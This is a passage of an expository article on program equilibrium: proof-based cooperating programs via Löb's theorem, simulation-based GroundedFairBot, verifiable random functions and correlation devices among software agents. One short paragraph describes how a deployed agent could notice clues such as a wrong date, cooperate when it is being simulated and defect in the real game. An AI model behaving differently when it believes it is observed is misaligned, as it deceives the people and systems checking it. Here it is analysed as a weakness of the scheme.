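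A proof here is a string of symbols in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check it. The usual proof system is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, or an extension of it. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so a system for reasoning about numbers can also handle statements about programs. DupocBot searches all strings of up to *k* characters for a proof that the other program cooperates with DupocBot.

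DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because there is a short proof that the program will cooperate. It defects against a program that always defects, because a sound proof system can't prove the false statement that the program will cooperate. For the same reason, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it never gets −1.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, provided *k* is large enough. This outcome is harder to predict, because each program cooperates only if it proves that the other will, which seems to require a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on for ever. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95 per cent predicted that the programs would exhaust their search and defect.

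### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, explains this. If a system can prove □P → P, where □P means "P has a proof", it can also prove P.

Löb's theorem has the surprising consequence that a sound system cannot prove □P → P for every statement P. For example, if the system could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it could prove that 0 = 1, and it would be worthless. Proving that conditional amounts to proving that the system is consistent, so a sound system cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a special case of Löb's.

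Let P be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If P has a proof within the search limit, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so P is true. This follows from DupocBot's code, so the system can prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it can also prove P. Both copies find that proof and cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Call it Ψ, and let it mean "if Ψ has a proof, then the two programs cooperate". Logicians have a general method for constructing such sentences. The argument, leaving aside the search limit, runs as follows:

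1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that Ψ has one.
2. From Ψ, and the fact that Ψ has a proof, the system can derive that the programs cooperate.
3. The programs' searches find this derivation, so the programs do cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 establish that if Ψ has a proof, the programs cooperate. This is Ψ itself, so Ψ now has a proof.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, the programs cooperate.

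The argument is finite, and it relies on only one fact about the programs, used in step 3, which is that each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. The programs therefore do not have to be copies of each other. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Their code gives □A → B and □B → A. If "A and B" has a proof, so does each part, which makes both true, and Löb's theorem applies again. Barasz and colleagues show that two such programs can cooperate even if they use different programming languages and different proof systems.

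The same argument does not prove that the programs defect. DupocBot defects when it fails to find a proof of cooperation. To get from "there is a proof that DupocBot defects" to "DupocBot defects", the proof system would have to show that there is no proof of cooperation, which would require proving its own consistency.

Two copies of DupocBot are a program equilibrium. Each player gets 2, and a player who switches programs cannot get 3, because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the cooperation from Löb's theorem and the soundness of the proof system, and separately examines whether the pair is stable against deviations. Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot also cooperates with many other programs. Critch and colleagues describe one that searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". It cooperates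 with its own copy and with DupocBot.

### How long a proof the program may look for

If the limit *k* on proof length is too small, DupocBot finds no proofs and defects against everyone. CupodBot makes the opposite error, because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. With a limit of 10 characters, it cannot prove even that a program with the single instruction "defect" will defect, so it cooperates and gets −1. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough for that proof.

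Löb's original theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, so Critch proved a version that does. One general proof can cover all large values of *k*. Applying it to a particular *k* requires writing out the number, and the number of digits grows much more slowly than *k* itself (a billion has only ten digits). The proof therefore fits within the limit once *k* passes some threshold, which Critch showed to exist but did not calculate. Critch also proved that differently written programs cooperate if each responds to a proof of the other's cooperation, both limits are large enough, and each program's limit increases with the length of the other's code.

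Searching all the strings in alphabetical order would take far too long, since 50 symbols can form about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters. But the theorem does not depend on the order of the search, so Critch and colleagues suggest that both programs could start with the known proof of their cooperation and finish in a fraction of a second. A player could also send the proof along with its program, so that the other program would only have to check it.

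### DupocBot against CupodBot

Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot because it cooperates whenever it is in doubt. If there is a proof that CupodBot defects against its copy, CupodBot finds it and defects, so Löb's theorem supplies a proof of defection. Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations adopt rules like DupocBot's before revealing their inner workings. If two organisations have been cooperating only because neither could predict that the other would defect, openness may end their cooperation.

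In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the code of one program gives the code of the other, but Critch and colleagues had pointed out that the swap does not extend to the proof checker, which might treat the two words differently.

Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system that treats the two actions alike. They extended Peano arithmetic with two symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

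DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Each statement is the other with the actions exchanged. Since both programs have the same limit, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, so DupocBot would have proved something false. A sound proof system rules this out, so both searches fail. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1. This result holds for every *k*, but only for proof systems with the required symmetry.

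The table gives the payoffs for large limits, with the row program's payoff first.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| **CupodBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

### Checking the theory by machine

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean 4, a language whose core program checks every step of a proof. The code contains about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months. A reader has to examine only ten definitions to trust the results. For the bounded version of Löb's theorem, Critch and colleagues had assumed that a system can verify its own proofs with effort proportional to their length. Duclaux and colleagues proved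 a weaker bound for their system, which is enough for the theorem.

They also found a mistake that shows that intuition is unreliable here. Critch and colleagues had described a program meant to pre-empt exploitation, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". As an easy exercise, they asked what it does against a program that always cooperates, and answered that it cooperates. It actually defects against every program once its limit is large enough. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. A proof that the program defects is therefore also a proof of "if I cooperate, the other program defects", and finding it makes the program defect. Because this reasoning can itself be formally proved, Löb's theorem implies that the program does defect.

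### Cooperation that depends on a failed search

DupocBot gets only 2 against a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit such programs. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against one that always defects. In their model, which has no limit on proof length, PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

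The second condition is hard to prove. FairBot defects against a defector because its search for a proof fails, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that such a search fails without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore checks the second condition in a stronger system that adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom.

When a proof search has a length limit, there are only finitely many proofs to check, so the system can prove that a failed search fails. But that proof may be longer than the limit. Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that searches for a proof that it will defect, and cooperates if it finds one. In a sound system, no such proof exists within the limit, because finding it would make the program cooperate. The search therefore fails and the program defects, so "this program defects" is true but has no proof within the limit. If every failed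 search had a proof of its failure within the same limit, this statement would also have a proof within the limit.

Some outcomes therefore depend on exactly how long these proofs are. When PrudentBot uses one limit for both conditions, two copies of it cooperate if the proofs fit within that limit and defect otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues link such cases to an open question in logic about how long a system's proof that it contains no contradiction of up to *n* symbols must be. Logicians know that the length must grow at least as fast as some small power of *n*, but not whether about *n* symbols are enough. Duclaux and colleagues usually assume that the proofs do not fit, but also work out what follows if they do.

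Even a straightforward cooperator can run into this problem. One example program cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, and it checks for CupodBot by searching for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. Against DupocBot that search fails, so the program cooperates, but it is unknown whether DupocBot can prove this within its limit. If the program compared the source code directly, DupocBot could presumably prove that it cooperates, because the proof could follow the comparison's few steps. A program meant to get DupocBot to cooperate should therefore cooperate because it has found something, rather than because a search has failed.

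### When the other program is a neural network

Text comparison still works when the other player submits a large neural network and publishes all its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A short program can check that both sides use the same weights and instructions, even if nobody understands what the weights do. But a little extra training on one side changes its weights, so the check fails and cooperation ends.

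DupocBot would need a proof that the network cooperates with it. If the network uses no randomness, a complete record of its calculation on any single input proves its output for that input. But a large network performs many billions of operations for each word it produces, so a proof limited to a billion characters would not cover even one word. A shorter proof would need some general fact about the network, like the line in DupocBot's code that makes it cooperate once it finds a proof, but a network has no such line. Thousands of tests in which the network cooperated would be good evidence but not a proof, so DupocBot would defect. If the network cooperated anyway, it would get −1.

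Critch and colleagues consider it an advantage that DupocBot rewards programs whose cooperation is easy to verify and gives nothing to unreadable "spaghetti code". That incentive is of little use if nobody knows how to make a capable network readable. Duclaux and colleagues say the gap between their small programs and large networks is a main obstacle to applying the theory, and they hope research on the internal workings of networks will help close it.

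A less strict standard may be enough. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof that the other program cooperates with at least a given probability, and if it finds one, cooperates with that probability itself. If the probability is 95 per cent, two such programs both cooperate at least 90 per cent of the time. This still requires a proof about the probability, but the incentive to cooperate does not depend on proof. Suppose a checker cooperates with a fraction *r* of genuine cooperators and, by mistake, with a fraction *e* of defectors. With the standard payoffs, a player who faces the checker expects 3*r* − 1 from cooperating and 3*e* from defecting. Cooperating is better if *r* exceeds *e* by more than one third, which even a fairly poor checker might achieve. However, *e* has to hold for networks built to fool the checker, and tests on ordinary networks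 may be a poor guide to those.

The player could also put the network inside a small conventional program that makes the binding decisions, so a proof would have to cover only the outer program. In the Demand Game, the outer program could refuse to send an army whatever the network recommended. But it could not guarantee that the network would bargain as if a harmless clash were worth −3, because that depends on how the network makes decisions.

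## Randomisation and the simulation of other programs

A program can run a neural network that nobody can prove anything about. Running the other program is the most direct way to find out what it will do, but two programs that run each other never stop. The runs end if each program occasionally, at random, acts without running the other. Randomness also has an older use in game theory, which is to stop an opponent from predicting a player's choice.

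### Mixed strategies and matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always do better by showing the other side. Each player therefore needs a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each side. If the column player shows heads with probability *p*, the row player expects 2*p* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*p* from tails. The larger of these is 0 when *p* is 1/2 and positive otherwise. The row player's minimax payoff is therefore 0, and the column player can limit the row player to it only by showing heads with probability 1/2.

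In a program game, a deterministic program always loses at matching pennies to a program that runs it and picks the winning side. Punishments can have the same problem. Defecting is enough to punish a deviator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a game like matching pennies the punishing program has to randomise. Otherwise the deviator's program could work out the punishment in advance and get a payoff of 1 instead of an expected payoff of 0.

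The draw must also be private, meaning that only one program sees it and that it is independent of the other programs' draws. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors with an internal random number generator. An opponent who can predict the generator wins every game, but one who learns only that the robot plays each action with probability 1/3 gains no advantage. Source code normally reveals these probabilities, but it reveals the draw only if it also contains everything that determines the draw.

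### Running the other program and copying it

The obvious way to use simulation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to run the other program and copy its action. This leads to cooperation if one player submits such a program first and the other responds, since the second player gets a payoff of 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If both players submit such a program, each simulates the other and neither ever halts.

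Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this problem with one extra step. The program, known as GroundedFairBot, works as follows:

1. With a small probability ε (epsilon), cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its action.

Suppose two copies meet and ε is 0.05. Each run has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain and otherwise starts another run. The chain averages 1/ε, or 20, runs, and the chance that it goes beyond 100 runs is about 0.6 per cent. The chance that it never ends is zero. The last run cooperates, the run before it copies that action, and so on back to the first. Both players therefore always cooperate.

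Now suppose one player switches to a program that cooperates with GroundedFairBot with probability *q*. GroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. With the standard payoffs, a player gains 3 if the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating itself, so the player who switched expects

3[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − *q* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

If ε is below 2/3, this rises with *q*, so the player does best by always cooperating, which yields 2. Two copies of GroundedFairBot therefore form a program equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) includes the boundary case ε = 2/3, where the player gets 2 whatever it does.

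Unlike DupocBot, GroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with a defector. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain longer:

| ε | Average runs between two copies | GroundedFairBot's payoff against a defector | The defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 20 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 4 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) suggested to Oesterheld that this back-and-forth simulation is wasteful, since DupocBot only has to find one proof. Oesterheld largely agreed and proposed that a program could first check whether its opponent is another GroundedFairBot. If so, it could work out the result without running any simulations.

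The design resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Acting without simulating the opponent corresponds to the first round. Oesterheld shows how to convert other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way, provided they depend only on the opponent's last move. This excludes "win-stay, lose-switch", which repeats or reverses the player's own last move.

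The equilibrium also depends on programs behaving the same way in a simulation as in the real game. The model guarantees this because programs receive the same input in both. A deployed agent might notice a difference, such as a wrong date or a missing network connection. It could then cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game, which would give it a payoff of 3.

### Rewritten and unreadable programs

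GroundedFairBot responds only to what the other program does, so an added comment or a different programming language makes no difference to it. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that it also cooperates with programs that rely on proofs, such as DupocBot. If DupocBot finds a proof that GroundedFairBot will cooperate with it, DupocBot cooperates. GroundedFairBot then cooperates too, whether it copies DupocBot or acts without simulating it. So if there is a proof that GroundedFairBot cooperates, it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

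PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with GroundedFairBot. It requires a proof that its opponent defects against a defector, but GroundedFairBot does so only with probability 1 − ε. If PrudentBot instead requires a proof that this probability is at least some threshold, the two programs cooperate as long as the threshold is no higher than 1 − ε. CliqueBot still defects against all of these programs.

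Simulation also suits programs that are too opaque for proofs. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a successful simulation is a concrete proof of what the simulated program does. For a large network, it is also far easier to obtain than the formal proof DupocBot would need. Cooper and colleagues therefore consider simulation more practical than proof. However, it still takes a lot of computation, because a chain of 20 runs means running large models 20 times. The program must also be able to choose an input and run its opponent on it.

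### Two opponents to simulate

With three players, the natural extension of GroundedFairBot runs both of its opponents whenever it does not cooperate immediately. Each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, or 1.9 when ε is 0.05. The average number of runs ten levels down is more than 600.

Most of the time, the process never finishes. Let *h* be the probability that a run eventually halts. It halts if it cooperates at once or if both of the runs it starts halt, so

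*h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*².

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and Cooper and colleagues prove that *h* cannot exceed the second. When ε is 0.05, the chance of halting is therefore only about 5 per cent. Raising ε above 1/2 would fix this, but each program would then ignore the others more than half the time.

In some games, each program can sustain cooperation by simulating just one opponent chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues consider a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including itself, and each defector keeps 2. If one player always defects and ε is 0.05, each of the others defects about 90 per cent of the time. The defector gains 1 by keeping its contribution but loses about 1.8 because the others defect. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium as long as ε is at most 1/3.

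This fails when a punishment has to target the right player. In another of their games, the first player can punish the second or third only by taking 3 points from one and giving them to the other. If the first player simulates the second and sees a defection, it can't tell whether the defection was unprovoked or a punishment of the third. Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs receive, which works best when all programs share those numbers.

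### Finding out the odds

Suppose Aliceland promises that its commission will demand the desert with probability 1/4, and the commission then demands it. Bobbesia cannot tell from this single demand whether it resulted from the promised draw or whether the commission would have made it anyway.

Running the program several times reveals more than running it once. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the first player can keep $3 or send it to the second player. If sent, the money doubles to $6, and the second player can be greedy and keep it all or be fair and return $4.

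| | Greedy | Fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Send** | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

Suppose the first player's program runs the second player's program once and sends the money if the result is fair. If the second program is greedy with probability *q*, its owner expects (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*). This is 2.25 when *q* is 1/4, compared with 2 for a program that is always fair, so occasional greed pays. If the first program instead runs the second twice, with independent random numbers, and sends only if both results are fair, the owner expects

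(1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) = 2 − 6*q*² + 4*q*³,

which is never more than 2. The second run removes the incentive to be greedy.

Knowing the exact odds would help the first player less if it chose its best reply. It would send the money whenever *q* was below 1/4, so the second player could set *q* just under that and expect almost 3. Kovařík and colleagues find the same temptation in a similar game, where the owner of a robot that always cooperates can lower the robot's rate of cooperation to about 83 per cent before the other player walks away.

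Rare defections take many runs to detect. A checker needs 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a program that defects one time in twenty.

### Proving that a draw was honest

A player may cheat on the draw even if everyone knows the odds. Computers often produce random numbers from a seed, a short secret string that a fixed formula expands into a long sequence. Micali, Rabin and Vadhan (1999) point out in *Verifiable Random Functions* that nobody without the seed can tell a correct value from an invented one, so the seed's owner can announce whatever value suits it. The owner can also try one seed after another until one gives the result it wants. If Aliceland's commission wants to demand the desert, secretly trying up to ten seeds raises its chance of a draw that allows the demand from 25 to 94 per cent.

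Publishing the sampling code shows which odds the program is meant to use, but it doesn't show that the program used a seed that was chosen fairly. Publishing the seed as well would let anyone recompute the draw, but in matching pennies it would also let the opponent win every time.

The owner can instead commit to a seed before the game. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint that in practice matches only that seed, then reveals the seed after the game. The draw should depend on something the owner learns only after committing, such as a number from the other player. Otherwise the owner could try many seeds and commit to one that produces the draw it wants. Revealing the seed exposes every other draw made from it, so the owner needs a new seed for the next game.

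A verifiable random function avoids this last problem. Its owner has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For any input, the owner can use the secret key to compute a random-looking value and a proof that the value is correct. Anyone can check the proof with the public key, but no one else can predict a value before the owner releases it. The owner can prove only one value for each input, even if they chose the public key dishonestly.

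Micali and colleagues built the first such function from the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. The public key contains a very large number *m* and another number *r*. To produce a value, the owner calculates a root of *r* modulo *m*, with a different root for each input. This is easy for somebody who knows the prime factors of *m* and, as far as cryptographers know, infeasible for anybody else. Anyone can check the root by raising it to the corresponding power and seeing whether the result is *r*. Only one root passes this test, and further steps turn it into random-looking bits.

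In the Demand Game, each commission's program could come with a public key. Once both programs were in place, the commissions would agree on an input that neither could have known earlier. Each program would compute a value from this input, demand the desert if the value fell in the lowest quarter of the range, and publish a proof of the value after acting. A commission that disliked its value could still ignore it and blame a technical fault for the missing proof, so the agreement would have to treat a missing proof as a breach.

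The owner might also pick a key that skews its draws. The 1999 definition guarantees random-looking values only for honestly generated keys. This matters for blockchains that choose a leader by lowest value, because a participant with a skewed key can win more often and collect more rewards. Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues, in *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions*, analysed 20 constructions whose security proofs do not treat a hash function, which scrambles data into a short string, as a perfect source of randomness. None met the strictest standard against skewed keys, and 13 failed even the weakest. In one attack, the owner chooses a key for which 128-bit inputs can produce only about 8,000 different values, and so has a fair chance of guessing the value before the input is known.

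Adding a hash step can prevent such attacks if the hash function behaves like an ideal random function. *RFC 9381*, a technical specification for verifiable random functions by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, describes one version based on RSA and another based on elliptic curves. The elliptic-curve version's outputs are unpredictable even when the key is chosen dishonestly, provided that the checker validates the key and the input is unpredictable. The RSA version lacks this protection, so the elliptic-curve version is the better choice for agents that do not trust each other.

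### Agents built on language models

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and separate sampling code then picks one. An agent built on a language model may therefore play a mixed strategy even if nobody designed it to.

An agent's odds of choosing each action depend on a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent at temperature 1, the split becomes about 94 to 6 at temperature 0.5 and 67 to 33 at temperature 2. An operator can change an agent's strategy this way without altering its weights or prompt, so disclosing the odds means disclosing the sampling settings too. Even then, an agent that reasons at length before it acts could reach the same action through a vast number of texts, so outsiders can only estimate its overall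 odds by running it many times.

At temperature zero, the sampling code always picks the most probable token, so in principle a single simulation reveals what the agent will do. This predictability helps an agent that wants GroundedFairBot to cooperate with it. But in matching pennies, an opponent with a copy of the agent could predict every move and win every round.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero or with a fixed seed. Computers round each result, so the order in which a server adds numbers can change the total, and that order may depend on what else the server is processing. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, after which the two texts diverge. Rerunning an honest agent may therefore produce a different action, and a dishonest agent's owner can blame a mismatch on rounding. A reliable check needs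 the same software, hardware and order of calculation as well as the same seed. If an outside company hosts the model, the players may control none of these.

It would be safer for the model to output a probability for each action and for a short conventional program to pick the action using a verifiable random function. The conventional program should also handle GroundedFairBot's blind cooperation, because a model instructed to cooperate 5 per cent of the time may not do so at that rate. The model might still output different probabilities on different runs, but the other player could see those probabilities and check the program's choice against them.

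## Correlation devices and how software agents can build one

A private random draw makes a player hard to predict, but it can't stop two players from clashing when each must choose without knowing what the other will do. *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of two drivers who reach a crossroads together. Each gets a payoff of 1 for crossing alone, 0 for waiting and −100 for a crash. If the drivers decide separately and neither has priority, their equilibrium is for each to cross with probability 1/101. They then average 0 and crash about once in 10,000 meetings. A traffic light that shows green to one driver and red to the other prevents the crashes and gives each driver 0.5 on average. The light needs no enforcement, because a driver who sees red expects the other to cross and so does better by waiting.

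The traffic light is a correlation device, a source of random signals that are linked across players. The device draws a combination of signals from a probability distribution that everybody knows, and shows each player only that player's own signal. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over recommended actions that each player wants to follow as long as the others do. Write σ(*a*, *b*) for the probability that the device recommends *a* to player 1 and *b* to player 2. The condition for player 1 is that, for every recommendation *a* and every alternative *a*′,

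Σ σ(*a*, *b*) *u*₁(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ σ(*a*, *b*) *u*₁(*a*′, *b*),

where the sums run over player 2's possible recommendations *b*. Player 2 must satisfy the same condition. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the signals are independent, so a player's own signal says nothing about the other player's.

### Three cards in a game of Chicken

Aumann's idea works well in this version of Chicken:

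| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a correlation device, the game has two equilibria in which one player dares and the other swerves, and a symmetric equilibrium in which each player swerves with probability 2/3. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player's expected payoff is 14/3 (about 4.67), and both dare one time in nine.

Now suppose a third party draws one of three cards, each with probability 1/3. One card tells both players to swerve, and the other two each tell one player to dare and the other to swerve. The third party tells each player only their own instruction.

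- A player told to dare knows that the other has been told to swerve. Daring yields 7 and swerving 6, so the player obeys.
- A player told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to dare or to swerve. Swerving yields 4 on average (half of 2 + 6) and daring 3.5 (half of 0 + 7), so the player obeys.

Each player averages 5, more than in the symmetric equilibrium. The average rises to 5.25 if the card telling both players to swerve has probability 1/2 and each of the other two cards has probability 1/4. A player told to swerve then expects 14/3 from either action and so has no reason to disobey. No correlated equilibrium gives the two players a higher total.

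The signals have to stay private. If both players saw the whole card, any player who learned that the other was about to swerve would dare, and the plan would fail. Self-interested players who see the same signal can use it only to choose among the game's Nash equilibria. In this game, no public lottery over those equilibria that treats the players equally gives each an expected payoff above 14/3.

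This creates a difficulty for agents that show each other their source code. They can safely reveal how they respond to each signal, but if they also disclose their memory or inputs, which show the signal they received, the extra gain from private signals disappears.

### Signals to obey and lotteries to honour

A correlation device cannot help if one action is best whatever the other player does, so the only correlated equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. But in the armed part of the Demand Game, a coin that both countries can see is enough to coordinate them. If heads means that Aliceland demands the desert, Bobbesia does best to refrain when it sees heads. Each country's expected payoff is then 1 instead of 0.75. The coin would still not make it worthwhile for either country to disarm, because having an army is always better.

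Players who have bound themselves to honour a draw don't have this limit. They can assign any probabilities to any outcomes in the lottery, and so reach any average of the game's payoffs. In Chicken, they could both agree to swerve and get 6 each.

A binding lottery can require its players to carry out an outcome that none of them wants. In the dispute over a sea passage that Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe, both countries might announce that they will send their navies. A lottery would then choose with equal probability between joint control, worth 2 to each, and war, worth −10 to each. The average payoff of −4 is better than certain war, but half the time both countries would have to fight. Sauerberg and Oesterheld allow any source of randomness that both sides can observe, which makes it possible to check afterwards whether the countries did what the draw required.

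Kalai and colleagues claim that commitment devices can replace correlation devices and strictly improve on them. In their game of fighting or relinquishing, commitment devices can give each player a payoff of 5, while the only correlated equilibrium gives each player 2 because fighting is always better. Commitment devices can improve on this because submitting a different device changes the action of the other player's device, whereas ignoring a correlation device's signal does not change what the other player does.

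### A lottery that the players draw together

The players in Kalai and colleagues' model use a jointly controlled lottery, so they do not need an outside source of randomness. Each player includes a number between 0 and 1 in its commitment. The devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3. For an even lottery, a result below 0.5 could mean that player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes, and any other result could mean the reverse.

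The lottery is fair if at least one player draws its number uniformly. Adding a fixed number to a uniform draw shifts every possible result by the same amount, wrapping round from 1 to 0, so all results remain equally likely. Player 1 therefore doesn't need to trust player 2's random number generator, only that player 2 chose without seeing player 1's number. If player 2 saw 0.7 and wanted a result of 0.3, it could pick 0.6. In the model, neither player can back out after losing, because both numbers are already part of binding commitments when the result becomes known.

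A contract can work the same way. In another of Kalai and colleagues' examples, two players want the same indivisible item. The one who gets it receives a payoff of 3 and the other receives 2, but both receive 0 if they fail to agree. Each player signs a contract and encloses a 1 or a 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, the first player gets the item, and otherwise the second does. A player who picks each number with probability 1/2 has an expected payoff of 2.5, whatever the other player writes.

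Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, describes a version for programs in which each one flips a coin to produce a bit, and a shared rule selects one outcome if the bits match and another if they differ. Istrate also calculates that without such a link, *k* players choosing independently among *r* equally good plans can get as little as 1/*r*^(*k*−1) of the payoff they would get by choosing together. For example, three players with four plans may all choose the same one only once in sixteen attempts.

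Random punishments must be kept as secret as the players' numbers. In Kalai and colleagues' construction, the punishment is already stored in the player's device, so they exclude devices that react to this part of the commitment. Agents that read each other's full source code would have to seal the choice of punishment, or draw it privately after both had submitted their programs.

### Simulating programs with a shared random sequence

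When three or more programs simulate each other, the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program's time step is how many numbers come before the first one below ε, the small probability of acting without simulating.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.05, so every program is at time step 3. Each program then proceeds as follows:

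1. It simulates all the programs, including itself, on the sequence that starts at 0.02. They are at time step 0 and act immediately.
2. It simulates them on the sequence that starts at 0.88, which puts them at time step 1, where they can see what happened at step 0.
3. It simulates them on the sequence that starts at 0.31, which puts them at time step 2.
4. It looks at the three rounds of simulated actions and chooses its real action.

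Every simulation starts from a lower time step than the program that runs it, so the process ends. A simulated program cannot determine how many steps come after its own, so it cannot detect that it is being simulated. In effect, the programs play a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Unlike a program that simulates one random opponent, they can also identify which program defected first.

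Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs. The programs can reach any payoffs that a lottery over outcomes can produce, as long as every player gets strictly more than its minimax payoff. A program could cheat by consulting its own private random numbers, but simulating it reveals this, and the other programs can then punish it.

If each program reran every simulation from scratch, the average running time would be infinite for small ε, even though the process always ends. But most of the simulations are duplicates. With three programs, there are only three distinct simulations at each time step, so programs that store the results finish in a reasonable time.

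### Three pirates with private coins

Cooper and colleagues use a game to show what goes wrong without shared randomness. Three pirates divide 30 gold pieces, and each can cooperate, defect by running off with extra gold, or hire a lawyer. If all cooperate, each gets 10. The table shows what the first pirate gets.

| The other two pirates | First pirate cooperates | First pirate defects |
|---|---|---|
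| Both cooperate | 10 | 14 |
| One hires a lawyer, one cooperates | 10 | 14 |
| Both hire lawyers | 9 | 9 |
| At least one defects | 0 | 14 |

The other two pirates can hurt the first when it defects only if they both hire lawyers. With shared randomness, they see the same simulated history, so they can coordinate on hiring them, and universal cooperation is an equilibrium.

Now suppose each program has only a private random sequence. The first pirate submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, using a number just after the ones that set its time step to decide. When another pirate simulates it at several earlier steps, every simulation uses that same number. The other pirate therefore sees the first pirate defect in all of the simulations or none, and sees no defection with probability at least 1/4.

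The second and third pirates run their simulations on separate random sequences. What one sees is independent of what the other sees, and of whether the first pirate defects in the real game. If they respond to a defection by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability at most 9/16. The first pirate gets 9 in that case. Otherwise it gets 14 when it defects and 10 when it cooperates, which averages 13. Overall it expects at least

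9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10¾.

If the others respond by defecting, the first pirate still gets 14 in the 3/4 of cases in which it defects. In the remaining quarter, it gets 10 if neither of the others has seen a defection, which has probability at least 1/16. Its expected payoff is therefore at least 10.5 + 10/64 = 10 21/32. Mixing the two punishments does no better. Either way, the first pirate expects more than the 10 it would get from cooperating, so universal cooperation is not an equilibrium.

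More elaborate simulations do not solve this. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs that use each other's code only by running it can sustain full cooperation in this game with private randomness alone, given a mild condition on halting. The proof looks at how deeply each program's simulations are nested, which depends on its private random numbers:

1. Let *t* be the greatest depth that the first pirate reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose it defects whenever it is at depth *t* or more.
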